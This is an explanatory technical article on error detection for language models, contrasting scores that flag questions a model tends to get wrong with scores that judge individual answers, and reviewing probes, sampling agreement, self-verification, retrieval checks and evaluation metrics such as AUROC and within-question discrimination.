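# Flagging questions a model is unreliable on versus flagging individual wrong answers

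## What the two kinds of flag tell you

Error detectors for language models score a model's answer, or the question it was asked, so that people or software can handle likely mistakes differently. Some detectors flag questions that the model tends to get wrong, while others judge one particular answer. Researchers often call both kinds of score "uncertainty" or "confidence" and evaluate them with the same statistic, but the two support different decisions. A score that is good at flagging questions can be no better than chance at choosing between two answers to the same question.

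A language model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose someone asks a model ten times who the third president of the United States was. It correctly names Thomas Jefferson seven times, but wrongly names John Adams twice and James Monroe once. A detector that flags questions gives all ten answers the same score, perhaps 0.7. A detector that flags individual answers can score each one differently, such as 0.9 for "Thomas Jefferson", 0.85 for a longer sentence with the same content, and 0.2 for "James Monroe".

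### Success rate, question flag, answer flag

Here x is the question, including any instructions or documents in the prompt, and y is one answer to it. The success rate p(x) is the share of the model's sampled answers to x that are correct. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If 7 of the 10 are correct, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. The rate depends on the model and on how much randomness the sampling allows. Without randomness, the model normally repeats one answer, so the rate is either 0 or 1.

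A question flag u(x) is a score that depends only on the question and the model, so it is the same for every answer the model might give. An answer flag c(x, y) scores one particular answer, so it can differ between two answers to the same question. A higher score on either flag means the answer is more likely to be right. Many papers score uncertainty instead, so their scores need a minus sign. The best possible question flag is the model's success rate on the question, and the best possible answer flag is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one.

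### P(IK) and P(True)

The distinction entered the language-model literature largely through work at the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied one score for flagging questions and one for flagging individual answers.

P(True) is their answer flag. The researchers sample an answer, paste it into a prompt beneath the question, and ask the model whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding a few examples improved it. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped.

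Kadavath and colleagues' question flag is P(IK), for "I know", the predicted chance that the model will answer a question correctly, made without considering any proposed answer. They added a "value head" to the model, a small extra output that produces a single number, and read it at the last token of the question. For training, they sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. The training loss for that question is −20 log q − 10 log(1 − q), where q is the prediction. This is smallest at q = 20/30, so the head learns to predict the success rate, which they call "ground truth P(IK)".

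A question flag scores the whole input, including any text supplied with the question. When a model with 52 billion parameters was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%, but this rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. The score also partly reflects what the particular model knows, rather than only how hard the question is for any model. The researchers took two models of equal size with different training data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A could answer and 0.408 on those only B could answer; model B's was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The gap is only about six points, and general difficulty may account for much of the rest of the score.

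A success rate is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out to the team that a model picking integers at random would be right about 75% of the time when asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100.

### Uncertainty about an input, confidence in an answer

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, introduced notation for this distinction that later work adopted. Uncertainty, U(x), describes the whole spread of answers a model might give to an input, while confidence, C(x, s), describes one generated answer s. They compared this to a bell curve, where the variance describes the whole curve and the number of standard deviations from the mean describes a single value. They criticised earlier studies for using U(x) to predict whether a particular response was correct. In their own tests, on four models and three question-answering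 datasets, scores that could vary between answers typically did better when the target changed from a question's average accuracy to the correctness of each answer, while scores that depended only on the question stayed the same.

Lin and colleagues compute both quantities from the same batch of sampled answers, and this removes a common misunderstanding, that any score computed after generation must be an answer flag. One of their methods compares every answer with every other and records how similar they are. On the ten answers about the third president, counting two answers as similar if they name the same man, it works out like this:

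| Answer | Times sampled | Correct | Average agreement across all ten (question flag) | Share of the ten that agree with this answer (answer flag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | 7 | yes | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| John Adams | 2 | no | 0.54 | 0.2 |
| James Monroe | 1 | no | 0.54 | 0.1 |

The 0.54 is (7² + 2² + 1²) / 10². Computing it requires ten finished answers, but it is still a question flag because all ten share one value. The number of distinct meanings in the batch (three here) is also a question flag, as is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. You can tell the two kinds of flag apart by checking whether the score can differ between answers to the same question.

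An answer flag is easy to convert into a question flag. Lin and colleagues average P(True) over all the sampled responses. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use the confidence of the best-supported answer, which they call prompt-level confidence. A question flag can't be converted back into answer flags, because averaging discards the differences between answers.

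Researchers don't use "uncertainty" and "confidence" consistently. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, reserve "uncertainty" for the question. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, use "confidence" for the probability that one specific response is correct. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the difference using the capital of France, where uncertainty is the spread over Paris, Toulouse and Lyon and confidence is the probability of "Paris", but then treats the two words as antonyms for convenience. A survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, notes that a model can have low uncertainty overall and low confidence in the answer it happened to produce, which is common when software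 samples answers at random. For example, a model that answers "Jefferson" 95 times in 100 has low uncertainty, but on a run where it answers "Monroe", its confidence in that answer is also low.

A score computed for each answer can also carry mostly information about the question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored each response by averaging the certainty of the model's token probabilities over it. They tested four such measures on five open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For every model and every measure, the scores were better at ranking questions by success rate than at telling right from wrong responses to the same question. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, they were close to chance at telling right from wrong responses. Only a test on labelled answers can show whether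 differences in a score indicate which answers to a question are right.

Answerability is separate from both flags. A question is answerable if it has a determinate answer and rests on true assumptions, whatever the model knows. Lin and colleagues point out that in 2023, the year of the Philadelphia Eagles' latest Super Bowl win was arguably 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model may split its answers between the two years even if it knows both facts.

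### Getting a score from inside the model, and grading it

As a model reads or writes text, it computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each layer for each token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, here to predict whether an answer is or will be correct. A linear probe, the simplest kind and the one used in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The kind of flag a probe produces depends on which token's hidden state it uses. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden state after the model has read the question and before it has written anything, so its probe is a question flag, and a successor to P(IK) that needs less compute. A probe that uses the hidden state at the last token of a finished answer can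 be an answer flag.

The usual grade for any of these scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Kadavath and colleagues report 0.864 for P(IK) on held-out trivia. Their cases are questions, which count as known if the success rate exceeds one half. Matta and colleagues report 0.596 for a P(True) score and 0.825 for the share of agreeing samples, from a 30-billion-parameter model on 1,500 factual questions. Their cases are individual answers to many different questions, so their numbers measure a different ability from the P(IK) figure.

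Within-question discrimination is stricter. It compares each correct answer with each wrong answer to the same question and measures how often the correct one scores higher, counting ties as half. The ten answers above contain 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. The share of agreeing samples orders all 21 correctly. A question flag ties on every pair, so it gets exactly 0.5, and no improvement to it can change that. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) sets this out formally for any score that is constant across attempts at one problem.

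AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration depends on their values. Among cases scored 0.8, about 80% should be correct. A detector can be well calibrated without using any information about individual cases. Matta and colleagues give the example of a detector that always outputs the model's overall accuracy and so has a calibration error of exactly zero.

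### Acting on a score

The system delivers an answer if the score is at or above a cutoff τ and withholds it otherwise. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the two quantities that the choice of cutoff trades off. Coverage is the share of questions on which the system delivers an answer, and selective risk is the share of delivered answers that are wrong. Suppose ten users ask about the third president and each receives one of the ten answers. If each answer is scored by the share of samples that agree with it, a cutoff of τ = 0.5 delivers only the seven Jeffersons, for a coverage of 0.7 and a risk of 0. If Adams had been the majority answer, the same rule would have delivered Adams. A question flag of 0.7 delivers all ten answers at τ = 0.5, three of them wrong, and none at τ = 0.8.

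A system that holds back a case can either abstain, which means declining to answer, or defer, which means passing the case to a person. Usage of these terms varies. *GLiDE* (2026) reserves "abstention" for an "I don't know" option that a model learns during training to choose, and uses "deferral" for anything that the surrounding software holds back with a threshold. People who review deferred cases have their own error rate. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026) argues that a deferral rate alone cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, since it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases.

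A score can also decide which model answers a question. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routing from cascading. Routing picks a model based on the question, before any model has generated an answer, so it can use only a question flag. A cascade runs a cheap model first, scores its answer, and moves to a more expensive model if the score is low, so it can use either kind of flag.

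### Two pools of questions

How useful a question flag is depends on the questions as well as the flag. Two invented pools of 1,000 questions each, with one answer per question, illustrate this.

In pool A, the model is right 95% of the time on 500 questions and 5% of the time on the other 500. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so it makes about 500 errors, about 475 of them on the second group of questions. In pool B, the model is right 60% of the time on each of 1,000 questions. It makes about 400 errors, which are equally likely on every question.

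A perfect question flag outputs the model's exact success rate on each question. On pool A it outputs 0.95 or 0.05. Marking the low-scoring half catches 475 of the 500 errors but also marks 25 correct answers, and the AUROC over all the answers is 0.95. On pool B the flag outputs 0.6 a thousand times, which makes it the same as Matta and colleagues' constant detector. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for separating wrong answers from correct ones, because every threshold marks either all the answers or none, and the AUROC is 0.5.

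The two pools differ in how much the model's success rate varies between questions. If each answer counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the variance of correctness is the variance of p(x) between questions plus the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) within them. For pool A that is 0.2025 + 0.0475 = 0.25, so 81% of the variance is between questions, where a question flag can detect it. For pool B it is 0 + 0.24, so all the variance is within questions, and only an answer flag could separate the 600 right answers from the 400 wrong ones.

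Real question sets contain some of each. Bulut took 148 cases in which one of two small open models had solved a mathematics problem on one to three of four attempts, and gave the model four more attempts. Out of eight attempts, the model succeeded on two or fewer in 55 cases, three to five in another 55, and six or more in 38. Bulut deliberately chose problems of intermediate difficulty, so these proportions will not carry over to ordinary use. But 58% of the cases again had mixed results on the four new attempts alone, which played no part in the selection, so chance in the first four attempts cannot explain all of the middling success rates.

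## Scoring one particular answer

An answer flag has to distinguish a model's right answers to a question from its wrong answers to the same question. Its developers therefore sample several answers to each question, grade each one, and train or tune the score on the questions that have both right and wrong answers.

### Collecting right and wrong answers

The less often a model answers a question correctly, the more answers need to be sampled. If it is right 5% of the time, ten samples have a 40% chance of including a right answer and 30 samples have a 79% chance. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) drew ten extra answers per factual question. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) drew 30, because correctness seemed to level off at about that number. Multiple-choice questions need no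 sampling. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) inserted each answer letter in turn into the model's reply, which gives every question both right and wrong answers, though some are answers the model would never have chosen.

Grading needs more care when flagging individual answers than when flagging questions. Suresh and colleagues counted a factual answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-1) reached 0.3. Earlier work had found that this rule matches human labels 96% of the time, but a cutoff that low can accept a wrong answer that resembles the right one. "John Adams" shares two of the three words in "John Quincy Adams", so it would count as a right answer to a question about the sixth president. One such mistake barely changes a success rate averaged over ten samples, but it reverses the comparison between two answers. Suresh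 and colleagues also labeled refusals as wrong, while Orgad and colleagues left them out. Excluding refusals makes the test harder, because a detector can spot "I don't know" from its wording alone.

If the training data has only one answer per question, each question has a single label, and a detector can in principle fit every label perfectly without using the answer. When a question has ten answers, seven right and three wrong, a detector that uses only the question can do no better than output the success rate, 0.7, for all ten. Reducing the training loss further requires using differences between the answers.

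Questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong offer no comparison between right and wrong answers. They still show how high the score should be overall, so a developer who drops them from training has to recalibrate the score afterwards on ordinary questions. All the answers to one question should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the detector can do well on the test by recognising questions from training.

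### Likelihood and agreement

The answer flag that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave its answer while generating it. For an answer with tokens t₁ to t_L, the summed log-likelihood is Σ log p(tⱼ | question, earlier tokens). The length-normalised version divides this sum by L so that long answers don't score low merely for being long.

Normalising likelihood by length can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose "Thomas Jefferson" is two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and a full sentence with the same content is twelve tokens with probability 0.95 each. The product is 0.72 for the name and 0.54 for the sentence, so the name ranks higher on summed likelihood. The average per token (the geometric mean) is 0.85 for the name and 0.95 for the sentence, so the sentence ranks higher on length-normalised likelihood. Normalising by length does not correct for how common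 the words are. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) pointed out in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a sentence's probability depends on this, so a true answer with a rare name can score below a false one with a familiar name.

Length normalisation is common, but it isn't always the better choice. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared scores with and without it on multiple-choice questions, letting each version pick an answer and then score it. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, AUROC was 0.555 with normalisation and 0.753 without. For a distilled DeepSeek model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, normalisation did better, with 0.614 against 0.578. Developers can compute both versions from the same token probabilities, so there is little reason not to test both.

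The share of agreeing samples (0.7 for Jefferson, 0.2 for Adams and 0.1 for Monroe) can be computed without token probabilities, and choosing the answer with the highest share is a majority vote. Suresh and colleagues note that this approach is limited when a question has several valid answers. If asked to name any US president, the model may give ten different correct names, each with a share of only 0.1.

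### Semantic density

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, designed an answer flag as an alternative to semantic entropy, which is a question flag. Their score measures how much of the model's output probability lies close in meaning to one particular answer. It takes four steps:

1. Sample M distinct reference answers to the question, using a search method that favours varied but probable answers. Record the length-normalised probability wᵢ of each.
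2. Have a small language-inference model compare the target answer with each reference answer. It outputs the probabilities that the two are equivalent, unrelated or contradictory.
3. Turn each comparison into a similarity Kᵢ, equal to the probability of "equivalent" plus half the probability of "unrelated". Equivalent answers get 1, unrelated ones 0.5 and contradictory ones 0.
4. Take the weighted average, Σ wᵢKᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

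If the weights were the counts 7, 2 and 1, and the comparison model rated each pair of different presidents as completely contradictory, the scores would again be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Semantic density replaces the counts with the model's own probabilities, so each answer needs to appear only once in the samples. It also gives partial credit to answers that partly overlap in meaning. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest using counts for models that don't provide token probabilities, though this requires more samples.

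They tested the score on seven open models and four question-answering datasets, using every distinct answer among ten samples as a target. Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations, including one tie. Its margin over length-normalised likelihood varied. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, semantic density had an AUROC of 0.866 against 0.834 for Llama-3-8B, while both methods had 0.828 for Llama-3-70B. The margins over semantic entropy were much wider, partly because semantic entropy can't rank answers to the same question. AUROC usually fell only slightly when the researchers cut the number of reference answers from ten to four.

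### Probes on the answer

A probe can use information in the hidden states that the output probabilities don't show. In an early example, Azaria and Mitchell gave two models of about 7 billion parameters 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, and trained a small neural network on the hidden states to label each statement. They tested the network on topics left out of its training. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Asking one of the models directly, after showing it a few labelled examples, gave about 54%. For five of the topics, they made false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", so the subject alone gave no clue and the network had to use the combination of subject and value. But most of the statements came from tables, not from the models' own answers.

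Orgad and colleagues tested which token to probe when answers are free-form. They defined the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and used another language model to find them. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, the probe's AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response, and 0.85 at the last exact answer token. On mathematics questions, the figures for the same three positions were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92. A probe that uses the finished response can therefore do worse than one that uses only the question, if it reads the hidden state at the wrong token.

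Each question in that comparison had one answer, so the researchers also compared different answers to the same question. For each question, they sampled 30 answers, picked the one the probe scored highest, and measured how often it was correct. Accuracy improved on all three tasks they tried. The gains were small where the model was already mostly right, and reached 30 to 40 points in some cases where it mostly gave a wrong answer or split evenly between two answers.

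Later results are less favourable. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports how well a probe separates right from wrong answers to the same question, using ten samples per question. The probe did well above chance, but below its overall AUROC on every dataset, and the share of samples that agreed on an answer worked about as well. Picking the answer with the highest probe score nearly tied with majority voting. These results are compatible with the earlier gains if those gains came mainly from questions where the majority was wrong or there was no majority. Such questions may be a small part of a dataset.

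A probe can also rank a correct response above an incorrect one to the same question by detecting something other than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 237 such pairs, using unfinished responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the incorrect response would state its answer earlier (185 pairs), but only 52% of the other 52 pairs, about the same as guessing. Much of its apparent ability to tell correct responses from incorrect ones may have come from detecting how soon they would state an answer.

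Probes also transfer poorly to new tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. The probes rarely beat a simple score from token probabilities, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A developer should therefore plan to collect graded answers from the task the detector will run on.

### CLAP and the choice of training answers

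Suresh and colleagues tested what happens when a probe trains on one answer per question. Their detector, cross-layer attention probing (CLAP), uses the hidden states of all layers at the answer's last token, while most probes use a single layer. A learned projection shrinks each layer's state to 128 numbers, a small transformer processes the shrunken states as a sequence, and a linear classifier outputs a score for the answer. They trained it for five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions and one set of yes/no reasoning questions.

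The table shows AUROC on sampled answers for three ways of training CLAP, averaged over the datasets. A greedy answer is the one a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Greedy answers only | Sampled answers added, in random batches | Sampled answers added, each question's answers in one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.899 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.881 |
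| Vicuna 7B | 0.911 | 0.804 | 0.933 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.697 | 0.763 | 0.765 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 0.696 | 0.744 | 0.749 |

Adding sampled answers helped every model, but it helped Alpaca and Vicuna only when all the answers to a question were in the same training batch. With random batches, the average over the five models was 0.778, no better than the 0.779 from greedy answers alone. With answers batched by question, it was 0.845. This is probably because each training step then compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the labels.

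The training data mattered more than the design of the probe. Adding the same sampled answers to the training data raised the average score of a linear probe on the last layer from 0.770 to 0.830, about 0.015 below CLAP. On greedy test answers, the added samples made almost no difference to either probe, so a developer who tests only on greedy answers would miss the improvement.

These AUROCs pool answers to different questions, so they don't measure how well a score separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Random sampling also produced many more errors. On trivia, 77% of Llama 7B's sampled answers were wrong, compared with 43% of its greedy ones. Some of the extra errors were probably easy to spot, since the AUROC of even a simple score based on output entropy rose from 0.690 on the greedy answers to 0.843 on the sampled ones.

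### Replacing a flagged answer

Flagging individual answers lets a system try again. Under Suresh and colleagues' rule, the model generates a greedy answer and CLAP scores it. If CLAP flags that answer, the model generates another, and the system abstains only if CLAP flags the second answer too. A question flag can't support this rule because it would give both answers the same score.

The researchers compared the rule with abstaining at the first flag, on three of the models and two datasets. They generated the second answer with DoLa, a method that adjusts the model's output probabilities by contrasting its last layer with earlier ones. The system withheld 51.5% of answers under the simpler rule and 27.0% under the new one. The 24.5% reduction they report is therefore in percentage points, and the relative reduction is nearly half. Accuracy on the delivered answers fell from 67.6% to 65.7%.

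The per-dataset results work out to about 33 correct and 15 wrong answers delivered per 100 questions under the simpler rule, and about 48 correct and 25 wrong under the new one. The new rule is an improvement only where the extra correct answers are worth more than the extra errors. It cut abstention by 33 points on the yes/no questions and 16 points on trivia, but by only 13 points overall when the second answer came from ordinary random sampling.

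### Asking a model to check the answer

In self-verification, the model that wrote an answer also judges it, as in P(True). Phalod tested whether this extra step is worth taking when likelihood scores are already available. Five open models of up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, and each then gave a probability that its answer was true.

| Model and dataset | Length-normalised likelihood | Summed likelihood | Self-verification |
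|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

Self-verification was clearly useful for the Qwen models and Phi-2 on the science questions. On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood beat self-verification for all five models under the default prompt, and TinyLlama scored well below chance because it tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones. Changing the prompt to ask Qwen2.5-1.5B to act as an auditor raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. Each question supplied only one answer, so all these figures reflect both how hard the questions were and how well the models judged the answers.

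*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training even small models to check their own solutions makes them much more accurate at it, and that the skill carries over to solutions written by other models. Better prompts also help. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging proofs, but up to about 25% less consistent from one attempt to the next. A set of prompts, each aimed at a particular weakness, brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

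A second model can also question the answer before judging it. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests a version called prover-verifier deliberation and is one of the few papers to run such a test on commercial models. A prover model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its choice with three to five checkable claims. A verifier model accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim. If challenged, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. The verifier gets at most 12 turns. The system treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

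On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The system marked 77% of the answers as reliable, and 84.2% of those were correct, against 52.2% of the rest. Forcing the verifier to make at least one challenge lowered the share marked reliable to 65% and raised the accuracy of those answers to 89.9%. Agreement among repeated samples was more accurate than either version of the system. All eight samples from Sonnet gave the same answer on 72% of questions, and that answer was correct 91.5% of the time.

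Deliberation is still useful because its mistakes differ from those of full agreement. Full agreement marked 12 wrong answers as reliable, and the stricter verifier did not accept the prover's answer on eight of those questions. Both methods marked the answer as reliable on 54% of questions, and 96.3% of those answers were correct.

The verifier has to know enough about the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the answers Haiku accepted from Sonnet were correct 15.2% of the time, while the remaining answers were correct about 22% of the time. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, accepted answers were correct more often than the rest, at 59.0% against 31.0%. A developer therefore needs graded answers from the intended subject to find out whether accepted answers are more or less likely to be correct.

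### Checking an answer against documents

All the signals so far depend on what some model has learned. Comparing an answer with retrieved documents adds outside information, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) identifies this as the most direct check on errors that a model repeats consistently and confidently. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), checking answers to one set of questions about scientists against the scientists' full profiles reached an AUROC of 0.987, while no probe or uncertainty score exceeded 0.657.

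When a system supplies documents with the question, as search-based assistants do, a detector can check whether the documents support the answer. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) built a toolkit for this in *SIRIN*, with three types of detector: probes, uncertainty scores, and judges, which are models that compare the answer with the documents. On answers that the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B wrote from supplied passages, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.784 and a combination of uncertainty scores had 0.690. A judge made by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on labelled examples reached 0.870, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.846 with no training on the task.

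The same toolkit can check before generation whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. That check is a question flag. Parchiev and colleagues combined both checks on a system that answers questions from stored conversations, with GPT-5.4-mini as judge:

| Checks applied | Accuracy of delivered answers | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 0% |
| Documents sufficient for the question | 72.5% | 21.2% |
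| Answer supported by the documents | 68.8% | 20.0% |
| Both | 79.3% | 35.9% |

Here the question flag alone did better than the answer flag alone, at almost the same rate of abstention. With probes instead of the judge, the answer flag did better, at 71.7% compared with 69.9% for the question flag. With both judge checks, the system delivered about 51 correct and 13 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 62 and 38 without any checks. However, an answer that faithfully repeats an out-of-date document will still pass, because support from a document doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

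### What each signal costs

| Signal | Extra work by the answering model | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | none | none |
| Share of agreeing samples | one generation per extra sample, often nine | comparing meanings, unless answers are short enough to match exactly |
| Semantic density | one generation per reference answer; four are usually enough | one or two calls to a small comparison model per reference answer |
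| Probe or CLAP | none if the system saves the hidden states, otherwise one pass over the text | a model call to find the exact answer tokens, if the probe uses them |
| Replacing a flagged answer | one more generation, for flagged answers only | a second score from the detector |
| Self-verification | one short pass | none |
| Prover-verifier deliberation | about 3 to 6 calls per question across both models, including the answer itself; about 29 with repeated attempts | none |
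| Check against documents | none | retrieval, if the system doesn't already do it, plus one judge call or one pass for a probe |

Agreement and semantic density can use the same samples to score every answer to a question, so a system that already generates ten candidates can score all ten without generating more. Probes need the least computation to run after likelihood. Suresh and colleagues estimate that CLAP needs at most about 40 million arithmetic operations per answer for a 7-billion-parameter model, while generating a single token takes about 14 billion. Most of the work for a probe is collecting labels beforehand. For each model and each factual dataset, CLAP was trained on 5,000 questions with 11 graded answers each, or 55,000 answers in total.

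## Testing whether a detector judges answers or only questions

A detector can get a high AUROC without telling right from wrong answers to any single question. In pool A, a perfect question flag scores answers to the 500 easy questions 0.95 and answers to the 500 hard ones 0.05. With one answer per question, the easy half yields about 475 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and the hard half yields the reverse. Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives 250,000 pairs:

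| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy half | hard half | 225,625 | right answer |
| easy half | easy half | 11,875 | tie |
| hard half | hard half | 11,875 | tie |
| hard half | easy half | 625 | wrong answer |

With ties counting half, the AUROC is (225,625 + 11,875) / 250,000 = 0.95. The detector is also perfectly calibrated, because 95% of the answers it scores 0.95 are right and 5% of those it scores 0.05 are right. But it gives all answers to the same question the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

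Collecting more answers per question doesn't solve this if the test still pools answers across questions. With ten answers per question, pool A has about 25 million pairs of one right and one wrong answer, but only about 4,300 of them are between answers to the same question.

### Within-question discrimination

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, used the same 95% and 5% in a thought experiment when they introduced within-question discrimination. If R⁺ and R⁻ are the right and wrong answers to question q, and c is the detector's score, then

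WQD = (1/N) Σ_q Σ_{a in R⁺} Σ_{b in R⁻} [c(q, a) > c(q, b)], with N = Σ_q |R⁺| × |R⁻|.

The square bracket equals 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this counts ties as failures, so a question flag, which gives both answers the same score, gets 0 instead of the 0.5 it would get if ties counted as half. The tie rule also matters for detectors with few possible scores, so it should be reported with any published figure.

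The formula weights all pairs equally. With 30 answers per question, an evenly split question contributes 225 pairs, while a question with a single right answer contributes 29. Zhou and colleagues instead compute the figure for each question and average over questions, excluding those with only right or only wrong answers. They add a separate index for ranking questions, which is how often, in pairs of questions with different success rates, the question with the higher rate also has the higher average score.

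A detector can also do better within questions than its pooled AUROC suggests. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one question score 0.9 and 0.8, and those to another score 0.2 and 0.1. Both within-question pairs are in the right order, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the right answer to the second question scores below the wrong answer to the first. This detector can be used to choose between answers to the same question, but no single cutoff separates all the right answers from the wrong ones.

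### Confidence-weighted voting

Taubenfeld and colleagues needed the measure to improve majority voting. Their method samples several reasoning paths, each ending in an answer, and asks the model how confident it is in each path. It then turns the confidences cᵢ into weights, exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T), and picks the answer with the largest total weight. A very large T makes all the weights equal, which gives an ordinary majority vote. A T near zero puts nearly all the weight on the most confident path.

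Giving right answers even modestly more weight than wrong ones can greatly reduce the number of samples a vote needs. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. An unweighted majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but fewer than ten are enough if right answers get twice the weight of wrong ones.

The researchers tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four datasets, two of mathematics problems and two of mixed knowledge and reasoning questions. They sampled 30 paths per question and compared four ways of measuring confidence: asking the model for a 0 or 1 ("verbal binary"), asking it for a number from 0 to 100, taking the length-normalised probability of the whole response, and P(True). The table shows averages over all models and datasets. Lower calibration errors and Brier scores are better. The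 Brier score is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome.

| Confidence method | Calibration error | Brier score | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved | Relative accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal binary | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Verbal 0–100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% | 0.8% |
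| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% | 1.1% |

The last two columns compare a weighted vote over ten paths with a majority vote. When the weights came from P(True), a majority vote needed 18.6 paths on average to match the accuracy of the weighted vote, so weighting saved 46% of the paths. The best-calibrated method, verbal binary, saved the least. Ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by savings, though a random ordering would match one time in 24.

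The published percentages probably count ties as half, although the formula counts them as failures. Verbal binary, which only gives scores of 0 or 1, reached 52.2%. If ties counted as failures, it would have had to give the right answer 1 and the wrong answer 0 in 52.2% of all pairs. That would make it a strong signal, but it was the weakest of the four.

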